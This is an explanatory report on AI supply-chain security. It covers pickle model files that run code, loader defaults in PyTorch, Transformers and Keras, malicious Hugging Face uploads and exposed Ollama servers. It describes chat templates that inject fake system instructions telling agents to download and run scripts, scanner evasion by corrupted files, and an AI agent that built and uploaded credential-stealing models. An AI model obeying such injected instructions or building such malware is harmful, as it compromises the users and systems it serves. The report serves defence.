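# Security in the AI supply chain: vendor defaults, compromised components and shared foundation models

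## How security passes from AI suppliers to users

The AI supply chain is the set of suppliers and components that companies use to build AI products: training data, models, software libraries, download sites, connecting protocols and hosted services. Almost no company that sells an AI product makes all of these itself. Sellers buy, rent or download most of them, and inherit the security practices of whoever made each one. "Upstream" refers to the supplier of a component, and "downstream" to anyone who builds on the component or uses the result.

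Suppliers pass both security problems and improvements on to their users. An intruder who alters one popular software library can get into companies that use it without targeting them individually. A developer who ships a server program without a password leaves its users' servers open, even if nobody has attacked the developer. When a hosting company tightens the encryption settings on the websites it runs, its customers benefit without having to ask.

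Published accounts divide the AI supply chain in different ways. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that agencies from seven other countries co-signed, lists data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, has four layers: data, model, application and infrastructure. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the British innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford University, has five, and groups data, algorithm and model as the "AI core". However it is divided, the AI chain differs from an ordinary software chain because data and models, as well as code, can carry faults, and nobody can read through a model the way a programmer reads through code.

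### The suppliers behind a customer-service assistant

A retailer might buy a chat assistant to answer questions about orders. The company that sells it, the application vendor, wrote the model's standing instructions and built the chat window and the link to the retailer's order records. The vendor holds a credential for that link, meaning a password, key or token that gives access to a system.

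Much of the vendor's product is other people's code. Its developers download libraries from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. One of those libraries may be an AI gateway, which passes requests to several model providers and holds the vendor's keys for all of them. New library versions enter the product through the vendor's release pipeline, the automated process that builds, tests and publishes each new version. Plexal and GCSCC count these pipelines among the "grey zones" of the chain, where control is unclear, because they commonly pull packages from public registries, updates often start automatically, and different teams or outside firms may look after different stages. A vendor can slow the intake of new versions by pinning, which means fixing a component to one exact version or file hash instead of taking the newest. A hash is a short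 fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning every code dependency by both version and hash.

The gateway sends the customer's question to a model, probably a foundation model, which is a large general model that many different products run on. A model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. If the vendor uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's machines, and the vendor sends text out and gets text back. Otherwise, the vendor downloads the weights as a file from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, and runs them on machines it owns or rents. Hugging Face had over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to Melina Beykou's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 guest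 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI.

Many downloadable models are derivatives of existing models. Some are fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples, such as transcripts of support calls. Others are made by merging two models or converting one to a different file format. A vendor that uses a derivative depends on whoever made it as well as on the laboratory that trained the original. The vendor also depends on the training data, which may come from web pages, bought datasets and contractors' labelling work. An attacker can influence this data without breaking into anything, by publishing pages that a later web crawl will collect.

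| Part | Who controls its security | What the retailer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Application and its link to the order records | The vendor; the retailer decides how much access to grant | The contract, the settings pages, the access it granted |
| Gateway and other libraries | Their maintainers and the registry; the vendor chooses versions | Nothing, unless the vendor hands over a list of components |
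| Hosted model | The model provider | Perhaps the provider's name and terms; not the weights or the servers |
| Downloaded model | Whoever published the file, the hub, and the vendor that runs it | The publisher's description, if the vendor names the model |
| Training data | Whoever collected and labelled it | At best, general categories of source |

Some survey evidence suggests that buyers see little of their AI supply chains. Plexal and GCSCC report that 78% of participants (about 14 people) described their organisation's view of its AI supply chain as limited or partial, and 28% (about five) said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. Only 18 people from 13 organisations completed the survey, but they came to a workshop on AI supply chains, so they probably know more about their suppliers than most buyers do.

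A buyer who finds a weakness may be unable to get it fixed. Beykou notes that customers may lack contractual leverage over firms several steps up the supply chain, and that each supplier can reasonably reply that it is only one link. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises buyers to ask vendors early how they check that a saved model is not compromised and how they avoid risk from a third party's poor practice, and to write the answers into the contract. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a shop with forty employees mostly accepts the product as offered.

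### Secure by design and secure by default

For a buyer like that shop, security depends mostly on the condition in which the product arrives. Officials want products to be secure by design and secure by default, terms defined in a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the NSA, the FBI and agencies of other countries in April 2023 and expanded that October. The text is also available as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*. A product is secure by design if its maker first assessed the likely threats and then built it to give reasonable protection against people trying to get into devices, data and connected systems. Secure by default is the part of secure by design that requires products to resist common attacks "out of the box without added charge", so that the customer need not change a setting or buy a higher tier. The agencies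 state that the guide also covers makers of AI systems and models.

In the retailer's case, a secure-by-design vendor would build the connection to the order records so that no shopper can retrieve another's order. A secure-by-default product would require a second proof of identity for staff logins from the first day and keep security logs without requiring a premium plan.

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for the principle in 1975, long before the terms were in use. They wrote that a system should refuse access unless a rule expressly permits it. Manufacturers often do the opposite because a product with fewer restrictions is easier to start using. They then publish a "hardening guide", a list of settings that the customer should tighten. The joint guide criticizes these documents because some are hard to find, others require the customer to write software,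 and some would not stop an attacker even if the customer followed every step. Each of perhaps millions of customers also has to repeat work that the manufacturer could have done once.

Most customers do not change default settings. Ruohonen (2024) gathered researchers' explanations for this in *SoK*, a review of 148 papers on secure defaults. Users may not know that a setting exists or may lack the skill to change it. They may fear that a change will break something. Some take the default as advice, assuming the manufacturer chose it for a reason. Ruohonen warns that much of this reasoning is speculative, and one study in his sample found that people frequently change their wireless network settings.

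The best numbers come from Microsoft, which offered the same protection first as an option and then as a default. The protection was multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Weinert, who led the company's identity security work, described the change in *Introducing security defaults* (2020). Microsoft estimated that multi-factor login would stop more than 99.9% of account break-ins at organisations, yet after years of promotion, only about 9% of users in organisations ever encountered it, even on the most optimistic measurement. The company then switched it on for more than 60,000 newly created customer organisations, and only "a few hundred" turned it off, mostly to use finer controls of their own. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first is a share of users and the second a number of organisations, and some of the new accounts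 were trials that may have been little used. Even so, it is hard to attribute so wide a gap to these differences. Weinert's *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022) reported that the default covered more than 30 million organisations and that most of them left it on.

People also leave default settings unchanged on home equipment, though to a lesser extent. ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) reports that 47% of 3,242 British internet users surveyed for the comparison site Broadband Genie had changed none of their router's default settings.

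Defaults have a larger effect in a supply chain because developers keep them too. Ruohonen's review includes evidence that developers tend to use whatever security features a provider offers ready-made. If a gateway library comes with a check switched off, the vendor may well leave it off, and the retailer will never learn that it could have been switched on.

Strict defaults also have drawbacks. According to one healthcare paper in Ruohonen's sample, saving a patient's life sometimes requires bypassing access controls, and another paper found that developers had introduced vulnerabilities by disabling security measures. A default that is safe today may also become unsafe as attacks change. These are good reasons to let customers override a setting and to review it from time to time, but weak reasons to ship the product with permissive defaults.

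### Four routes from a supplier to everyone else

A supplier's security, good or bad, reaches other organisations by four routes, and a single product can lie on all of them.

Copied files and packages contain whatever their maker put into them, along with anything an intruder added later. Beykou recounts that in the Shai-Hulud attack of 2025, attackers compromised a handful of widely used packages in a public registry and reached up to 25,000 projects through routine updates. The victims' software was set to fetch the newest version, which is a normal configuration.

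When a developer chooses a default setting and other people build on the product without changing it, that setting ends up in all their systems. This can happen without malicious code or an intruder at the supplier. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers that connect AI applications to tools and data, traces most of the exposure it found to the defaults of common templates and frameworks. Good settings spread in the same way. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) found that when many websites share a configuration, it is nearly always because a service provider deployed it on all of them, and that larger providers measurably raise the general level of security.

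Attackers can also exploit the credentials and connections that a supplier holds. The retailer gave its vendor a token for the order records. A thief who steals that token from the vendor can read the records too, and the requests look like the vendor's normal traffic. The retailer can lose the data this way even if its own software has no flaws.

The last route is reliance on the same model or service. If thousands of assistants send their questions to one hosted model, an outage at the provider stops all of them from answering, and a prompt that gets past that model's safeguards may work against many of them. Engineers call it correlated failure when many products fail at once because they share a component. This can happen even if the supplier is careful. Beykou makes the same point about the few plants that make advanced AI chips, where the danger comes more from the lack of alternatives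 than from any one firm being untrustworthy.

### Repairing a service and repairing copies

Fixes have to travel by the same routes, at very different speeds. When researchers find a flaw in software, it usually gets a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Users can learn of the flaw from the catalogue, but whether it then gets fixed depends on who holds the faulty component.

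Only the operator of a hosted service holds the program, so it can fix a flaw on its own machines and every customer immediately has the repaired version, including those who never heard of the flaw. Similarly, the system that issued a stolen credential can cancel it in a single step, although this does not retrieve data the thief has already copied.

When people run a downloaded copy, its author can publish a corrected version but can't install it for them. Each holder has to hear about the new version, decide to install it and do the work. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens for Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine. They scanned the internet daily for a year for publicly reachable Ollama servers and tracked five flaws with CVE numbers. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running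 a version older than the fix later showed a repaired version. These figures somewhat understate the repairs. Half of all the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, so some owners may have upgraded after moving to a new address, and others may have shut the server down or put it behind a firewall. People who leave a server open to the whole internet are also unlikely to be the most diligent about updates. But Xu and colleagues found that the improvement over the year came mainly from old addresses disappearing and new ones appearing with different versions, and very little came from owners patching the servers they already had.

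Pinning a component to a fixed version protects a vendor from a poisoned new release, but it also keeps the vendor on the old version, flaws included, until somebody changes the pin. Automatic updating delivers fixes without that step, but it also delivers poisoned releases, and Shai-Hulud spread through it. Model files are even harder to repair. If a laboratory corrects a flaw in its foundation model, the correction does not reach the derivatives that others have already made. Their makers would have to download the new weights and repeat the fine-tuning, and some will have lost interest in the project by then.

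A corrected default can also fail to reach existing customers, even in a hosted service. Microsoft turned on its security defaults for new customer organisations in October 2019. Older organisations had to have an administrator turn them on until mid-2022, when Microsoft began extending the defaults to them. It started with organisations that were not actively using older login software that the change would have blocked, and it let administrators postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it. Microsoft had been able to reach all of these customers from the start, but changing a setting that people's work depends on takes longer than fixing faulty code.

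## Model files that run code when loaded

A vendor that runs its own model usually has to download and open a file from someone it doesn't know. The format that most developers used for years can hold instructions as well as the numbers that make up the model's weights, and the library that opens such a file runs those instructions on the vendor's machine. The instructions can read whatever the vendor's program can read, including its keys for other services. Whether this can happen depends on the file format, which the publisher chooses, and on the loading library's default settings, which most users keep.

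### How opening a pickle file runs code

Pickle is the standard way to save objects in Python, the language of most AI software. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding a saved object, and Python follows them in order when a program loads the file. Most of the steps are routine, such as making an empty list, adding a number to it or storing it under a name.

Steps like these can't rebuild every object. Some objects, such as dates and neural network layers, have their own rules of construction, so pickle also has a step that fetches a named function from any Python library on the machine and another that calls the function with inputs from the file. A normal model file uses these two steps to call a function that assembles a tensor, the grid of numbers that holds a model's weights. An attacker's file can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call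 it too, because pickle doesn't check whether a function builds an object. The call happens during loading, before the user runs the model, and the remaining steps can still produce a working model.

Python's developers can't stop pickle files from running code when loaded without removing what makes the format useful, and their documentation has long warned people to open pickle files only from sources they trust. Machine-learning researchers used the format anyway, because it saves almost any object with one line of code. The developers of PyTorch, the library researchers use to build and train most models, based its files on pickle. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes a PyTorch model as effectively a compressed pickle file in a PyTorch wrapper.

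Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file starts with a plain-text list of each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, followed only by the tensors' numbers. The loader reads the list and copies the numbers into memory. The file has no way to name a function for the loader to call. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the code in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

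The drawback of safetensors is that it stores very little besides tensors. A program also needs a description of the network the tensors belong to, which it must get from the loading library or from other files the publisher supplies. Those other files can also be dangerous. The format does not affect how the model behaves, so a model trained to misbehave will still do so when saved as safetensors.

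### How PyTorch changed its default

PyTorch opens saved files with a function named `torch.load`. Before version 2.6, released at the end of January 2025, this function carried out every instruction in a pickle file unless the programmer added the option `weights_only=True`, available since version 1.13 in late 2022. With the option on, PyTorch uses a restricted reader that permits only a short list of functions, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors and ordinary containers such as lists, and stops with an error at anything else. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this rule in 1975, but for more than two years the option protected only people who knew to turn it on. Version 2.4 began to print a warning that the default would change, and version 2.6 turned the option on by default.

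Files that contained only weights opened as before, but loading now failed with an error if a developer had saved the whole model as a Python object or added extras such as a record of the training settings. A program that had worked for years could stop working after a routine upgrade.

Users can get around the error in several ways. They can add the class or function their file needs to the permitted list, which leaves the rest of the protection in place. They can write `weights_only=False`, which removes all of the protection for that file. Or they can set an environment variable that turns the protection off wherever the code does not set `weights_only`. Someone with a broken program and a file from a colleague will probably choose `weights_only=False`, because it always works and requires no knowledge of the file's contents. The risk is that the line stays in the code and later loads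 a file from someone else.

The restricted reader also had a flaw, found by the researcher Ji'an Zhou, that let a specially built file run code even with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch's maintainers published an advisory for it, CVE-2025-32434, in April 2025. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier but was already fixed in 2.6, so the new default was never vulnerable to it. It exposed users of older versions who had switched the option on, as PyTorch advised, and who may have put off upgrading because 2.6 broke their files. Hugging Face responded by changing Transformers, its library for running models, so that it no longer opens pickle weights with any PyTorch older than 2.6.

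A restricted pickle reader still follows instructions in the file, so its safety depends on its developers not having missed a way around the restrictions. Safetensors files contain no such instructions, so choosing that format is the stronger protection when a publisher offers both.

### The switches in Transformers and Keras

A separate danger comes from the code that defines a model's architecture. The Transformers library includes this code for common architectures. A publisher with a new one can put Python files in the model's repository and name them in the configuration file. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads and runs those files. The setting is off by default, and a model that needs those files won't load without it. Many people encounter the setting in sample code on the model's page, where the publisher has already turned it on.

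If a model needs its publisher's code to load, developers must either let that code run without restrictions or not load the model, even if the weights are in a safetensors file. In its documentation, Hugging Face advises developers to read the code in the repository and pin the model's version.

Keras, another popular library for neural networks, lets a model's author save a small Python function in the model file as a layer. Its `safe_mode` setting, on by default, blocks these functions from loading. Like PyTorch's restricted reader, it has failed at least once. In versions before 3.9, a specially built file could run code even with `safe_mode` on (CVE-2025-1550).

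| Setting | As delivered | What the protection blocks | Usual reason to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch `weights_only` | On since version 2.6, off before | Functions outside a permitted list | An old file holds more than weights |
| Transformers `trust_remote_code` | Refuses the publisher's code | Python files in the model's repository | The model has a new design |
| Keras `safe_mode` | On, for the newer `.keras` format | Python functions saved as layers | The model has a custom layer |

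### How widely developers use flagged models

All three libraries now have strict defaults, so the remaining risk is to people who run old versions or turn the protection off. The largest study of what developers do, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, Adelaide University, 2026), started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. Protect AI flags a model if loading its file could run hidden code, if its design contains a backdoor, or if it includes unsafe operations that execute when the model runs. The researchers then searched for the models' exact names in public GitHub code, in the "base model" labels of other Hugging Face models, and in Spaces, the demonstration apps that Hugging Face hosts.

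Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one GitHub project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 projects. Other people had built 419 derivatives on 136 of the models, and Protect AI had also flagged 43 of these derivatives. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Spaces. Projects that mention a flagged model had produced 185 software packages, most of them container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run).

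Apart from test files, the flagged model that developers mention most is lxyuan/distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative. It has over 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues counted 594 mentions in 449 projects, plus 82 Spaces and 24 fine-tuned derivatives. Only four of the derivatives had moved to safetensors. The others kept the older pickle-based format, although developers have to save a model again after fine-tuning it and could choose the safe format then. Most of the derivatives had no scan results, and several of those with results showed warnings about what their pickle files import.

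The researchers also examined how code handles the flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code, and converted each file into a graph showing how the model's name travels through the program. They then searched the graphs for the most frequent shapes and found 195 distinct patterns. In some, the name goes straight into a loading function. In others, it first passes through a variable or a helper function, or the program checks a condition before loading. These conditions were all practical, such as whether the file was already on the disk. None of the patterns included comparing the file with a known hash or checking who had published it.

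This last finding is weaker than it sounds. The search began with flagged model names, so the sample could not include developers who saw the scan results and dropped the model. The method also keeps only frequent patterns, so it would probably miss a check that only three or four projects perform. And a company might vet its models once, store approved copies on its own server, and have no checking code in the program. Still, if checking were common, some trace of it would probably have appeared among the 817 projects.

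The headline counts need more caution, because a flag means that a scanner detected something that could be dangerous, and scanners flag many harmless files. The most frequently mentioned flagged model, with 976 mentions in 350 projects, is a tiny test file that Hugging Face made for automatic checks of its software. Similarly, when the security company JFrog reported an earlier set of roughly 100 Hugging Face models with hidden behaviour in 2024, most looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to an Ars Technica report reposted by l33tdawg (2024) in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*.

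A mention in code also doesn't show that a program was infected. Nguyen and colleagues ran none of the programs, and they call their figures an approximation of potential exposure. Their examples include the automation platform Activepieces, which names the sentiment model in a plugin and publishes container images. The plugin is written in TypeScript, which has no standard way to open a pickle file, so the name more likely selects a model running on another machine. The figures could also be too low, because the search missed all private code and any programs that assemble a model's name while running.

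To better gauge real exposure, the researchers checked whether programs load the flagged models in a way that could trigger the problem. They counted 533 places where a program could open a dangerous file of this kind. In 272, the program used a convenience function for which the study lists no safeguard, such as the one that opens Ultralytics' YOLO image-recognition models. In the other 261, the programmer had left out a protective option or switched it off.

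A stricter default protects only programs that leave the option unset. A program that calls `torch.load` without mentioning `weights_only` is unprotected on PyTorch 2.5 and protected on 2.6, and the study does not record which version each project uses. The same uncertainty applies to 16 Keras cases, counted separately, in which the programmer did not mention `safe_mode`. Some of the 261 places may therefore have become safe in January 2025 without anyone editing the code. Explicit choices are harder to excuse, and no change of default would fix them. In 48 places the programmer had written `trust_remote_code=True`, and one research project downloads a flagged file and opens it with `weights_only=False`.

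### What the hub's scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face could in principle stop dangerous files before developers load them, and it has scanned uploads for unsafe code since November 2021. It later added Protect AI's scanner and began showing users the results before they download, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024), which draws on a Forbes report. Protect AI found over 3,000 malicious files when it began scanning the site in 2024. One was a fake model published under the name of the genetics company 23andMe. The model searched for cloud passwords and had thousands of downloads before anyone noticed it.

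Nguyen and colleagues report that Protect AI had made 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If both sets of figures describe the same scans, the scanner flagged fewer than 4% of repositories. "Suspicious" is a broad category, though, and a developer who has seen several false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

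Pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and look for functions known to be dangerous. This catches crude attacks, including copies of earlier ones. Scanning is weaker than PyTorch's restricted reader, which accepts only a few approved items, because a scanner can miss dangerous functions it doesn't recognise.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models that had got past Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan. Their maker had compressed them with an unusual method and damaged the pickle data partway through. Python carries out the steps in a pickle file as it reads them, so the harmful part at the beginning ran before Python reached the damage. Picklescan reported an error at the damaged spot and missed the dangerous functions ahead of it. heise online's *Hugging Face* adds that Protect AI's scanner and the antivirus program ClamAV reported no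 problem. According to Help Net Security, screenshots suggest the models had been on the site for more than eight months. They appeared to be a trial run of the method. Hugging Face removed them and improved its handling of damaged files.

Scanning also takes time. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by a writer using the name halaali198, reports that in March 2026 a model posing as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Some scanners had passed it, while others still had it in their queue. This is one person's account of their own discovery, but such delays are ordinary for a site that receives so many uploads.

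Other attackers leave the model file alone and rely on the site's reputation. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. The malware was in an accompanying script that users had to run. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that the attackers inflated the count to make the repository look trustworthy. Hugging Face has verified the profiles of large companies since 2022, and a cryptographic signature from the publisher would make such imitations easier to spot, but these protections only help users who check for them.

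In all of these cases, someone opened an account and uploaded a file like any other member. An intruder did break into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company had found no sign of tampering with public models.

### Harmful instructions in files with safe weights

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use GGUF, the format that Ollama and similar programs read, rather than pickle or safetensors. Like safetensors, GGUF stores weights as plain numbers, but the software that reads the files can still be vulnerable. In early 2024 Neil Archibald found that the software behind GGUF did not check files carefully enough, so a malformed file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly let an attacker take control of the program. Willison, in *GGML GGUF File Format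 Vulnerabilities*, notes that the developers had fixes ready within a week of hearing about the problem.

A GGUF file also contains a chat template. A language model takes in a single stretch of text, which the template assembles from the user's messages, the earlier replies and any standing instructions, adding markers to show who wrote what. The template is a small program written in Jinja, and it runs on every message. Whoever writes it can therefore insert instructions that the user never sees.

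The security company Pillar Security described this danger in 2025, noting that an attacker could show a clean template on the model's web page and put a different one in the downloaded file. That June, it informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running local models. TechIntelPro reports that neither treated the matter as a direct vulnerability and both left the vetting to users. There is a case for this, since a template can't do anything to the computer by itself and is readable text that anyone can inspect. Pillar Security agrees that templates are easy to check, but it thinks the problem is that people don't yet see them as code that needs checking.

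In November 2026 a researcher named Düzgün, who publishes as malspark, examined all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). He found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by 27 November.

Two of the five had Windows spyware attached after the weights. Programs that run GGUF models never read that far, so the spyware did nothing and the model answered normally. On 26 November the attacker replaced the templates with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran that command, it would extract the spyware and start it. Chatting alone did not infect anyone, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

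The other three models had no program attached. Their attacker targeted AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself, here with permission to run commands on the computer. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. In this case the user might never have seen the command. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

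malspark's own headline spoke of "2400+ victims", which claims too much. The two models with the spying program account for 1,946 of the downloads, and the copies that people fetched before 26 November had clean templates and nothing to set the program off. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, points out that the counter records downloads and not people. The small number of malicious models deserves similar care. The scan looked for hidden attachments and for openly suspicious templates, so five is a count of those tricks and not of all dangerous models on the site.

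Antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the five, which is unsurprising since the files contained no pickle. One of the attached programs was also compressed so that it no longer looked like a program. Düzgün has published a free tool that checks the template and the end of a GGUF file without running the model.

Reports differ on when Hugging Face took the models down. All five were still online on 27 November, the day malspark published. Faisal, writing on 28 November, reports that Hugging Face had already disabled them, after the count had risen to 2,807. A Hong Kong article by 黃, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, gives the same count but dates the complete removal to 29 November. The earlier date is more likely because Faisal's article was already out by then, and the time difference with Hong Kong may explain the later one. Neither article quotes Hugging Face. A copy of one of the models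 was still available in Ollama's library on 28 November, so users could still have found the trap there after the original was removed.

Switching from GGUF to safetensors would not remove this problem. Safetensors models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, and 黃 cites an analyst's warning that attackers can tamper with these templates in the same way.

A few days before malspark's report, JFrog found an attack that combined most of the methods in this story. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. On 24 November, a new account published files presented as a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They contained code for stealing credentials and no usable model. The code could run in three ways: through Python files named in the configuration, pickle files, or a chat template built to break out of its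 restrictions. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 built and uploaded the fake model. The agent then tested it on its own machine, where the code stole the agent's keys and posted them publicly on Hugging Face. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

Five hours later the same account published another fake, which contained no weights and therefore no pickle file. Hugging Face's scanners showed no warning. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim.

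Default settings would have stopped most of this. PyTorch 2.6 does not load the pickle files unless someone has turned the protection off, and Transformers runs chat templates in a sandbox that this one could not escape. Some servers that run models for many users do not sandbox templates, and the template could have worked on those. Pickle scanners do not examine the Python files, but these would have run only for users who had set `trust_remote_code=True`.

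## Model servers without authentication: Ollama and Ray

A vendor with a safe model file still needs a model server, a program that runs the model and responds to requests from other software. Anyone who can reach the server over the network can use it unless it has authentication, a check on who is asking that usually relies on a password or token. Ollama, which runs language models on a single computer, has no authentication for its local service. Ray, developed by Anyscale, spreads large computing jobs, including AI training, over a cluster, a group of machines that work together. It had no authentication until late 2025. The makers of both programs assumed that only trusted people could reach the software, and left users to make sure of it.

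### How a private Ollama server becomes public

By default, Ollama accepts requests only at the address 127.0.0.1, on port 11434. Every computer uses that address to refer to itself, so no other machine can connect. People who want to use the model from a second computer can set `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0`, which makes Ollama listen on all of the machine's network addresses. Ollama doesn't ask for a password before or after the change. A home router usually still blocks connections from the internet, but on a rented server with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can list, use and copy the models or add new ones.

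Some owners open their server without changing that setting. In *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, Cornelißen (2026) describes how this can happen through Docker, a popular tool for running programs in containers. Ollama's sample Docker command includes `-p 11434:11434`, which connects a port on the machine to one inside the container. By default, Docker opens that port on every network address the machine has. A common Linux firewall, ufw, doesn't block the port because Docker routes the traffic around the firewall. To limit access to the machine itself, the owner has to write `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` instead.

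Ollama's documentation also shows how to reach a server remotely through nginx, a web server that can pass requests on to other programs. Cornelißen points out that the example only forwards requests, so users have to add a login themselves. Ollama's default address is safe, but people who follow the documentation's examples can lose that protection without realising it. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that the maintainers have made clear they don't plan to add authentication.

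Other AI projects have the same default as Ollama. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), the security company Intruder's account of its own scan, describes many AI systems that their owners had put online without changing the default settings. When Intruder's team read the source code, they found that many of the projects leave authentication off by default.

### How many Ollama servers are reachable

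The best-known count comes from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries, based on 7.23 million observations over 293 days.

That figure is a total for the whole period, and far fewer servers were online at any one time. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once. About 13%, or 23,000, appeared in more than 100 observations and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The scans may also have counted some machines more than once, since home connections often change address. SentinelLABS found 56% of the hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home broadband.

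Other counts range from about a thousand to 300,000. TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reports that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found more than 1,100 Ollama servers with a quick search of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. LeakIX counted 12,269 without authentication in February 2026. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security company Cyera estimated 300,000 in May. Cornelißen reports the newest count, 7,675 open servers, which the security company Rapid7 found on 10 November 2026.

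Each company searched differently and over a different length of time, so these numbers don't show a rise followed by a collapse. A better guide to the trend is Censys's repeated count of 44 AI products, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*. The count rose from 164,088 addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. The workflow tool n8n alone accounts for 113,926 of these, so the growth may have little to do with Ollama. Cyera's estimate for Ollama alone exceeds Censys's total for all 44 products two months later, so if Ollama is one of the 44, the two companies almost certainly weren't counting the same thing.

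A reachable server may still require a login. Help Net Security's *AIMap* (2026) describes a scanning tool that checks for this by requesting the server's list of models. If the server returns the list, it is open to everyone. If it refuses with error code 401 or 403, the owner has set up authentication. SentinelLABS writes that the hosts it saw most persistently "often" lack authentication, so some of its 175,108 hosts may not have been open.

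SentinelLABS also reports that over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to use other software, and rates this as the most severe risk. The evidence for that rating is thin. Ollama lists tool calling as a feature of the model, which means the model can write a request to use a tool. A separate program has to carry out the request, and scanning the Ollama server can't reveal whether its owner runs one.

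### Traces that strangers leave

To find out whether strangers had accessed the 7,675 open servers it found in November 2026, Rapid7 read their model lists. Loading or creating a model on a server adds an entry to its list, and 4,209 of the lists (54.8%) contained entries that looked like the work of outsiders.

The most common were markers, on 3,091 servers, with names such as "zzvitals-beacon" and sometimes the server's own address. Models had been loaded from a bare internet address on 1,817 servers, which may include some of those with markers. The download shows whoever runs that address that the server accepts commands and can connect to the outside. Some markers from June were still there in November, which suggests that the owners had not checked their model lists for months.

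A marker shows that somebody changed the server, but not that they did anything else. On 55 servers, the entries contained paths to password files and other sensitive files. Somebody had apparently tried to read these files, but Cornelißen notes that there is no proof they succeeded. The method resembles exploiting a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, and Rapid7 doesn't know which versions the servers ran. The 54.8% could be too low, because visitors can delete their entries and someone who only uses the models already on the server leaves nothing in the list.

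The most obvious reason to seek out open servers is free use of other people's hardware. Sysdig, another security company, documented an attacker who found an open Ollama server, confirmed that it responded and then ran an attack tool on its model. The attacker didn't need a software flaw and faced no bill or usage limit. In Rapid7's scan, 79% of the servers listed a model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud. If the owner has logged the server in to an Ollama account, strangers may be able to use that account, and the owner may have to pay for that use as well as for electricity. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models and can't tell how many servers were logged in.

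When a server requires no login, strangers can also exploit other flaws in its software. NewMaxx describes one, CVE-2026-7482, that could let an outsider read parts of the server's memory, including keys and other users' conversations. Cyera disclosed it in May 2026, after Ollama had fixed it in February in version 0.17.1. Most owners of exposed servers probably did not install that version soon, because Xu and colleagues rarely saw such servers upgraded.

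### Anyscale disputes a vulnerability in Ray

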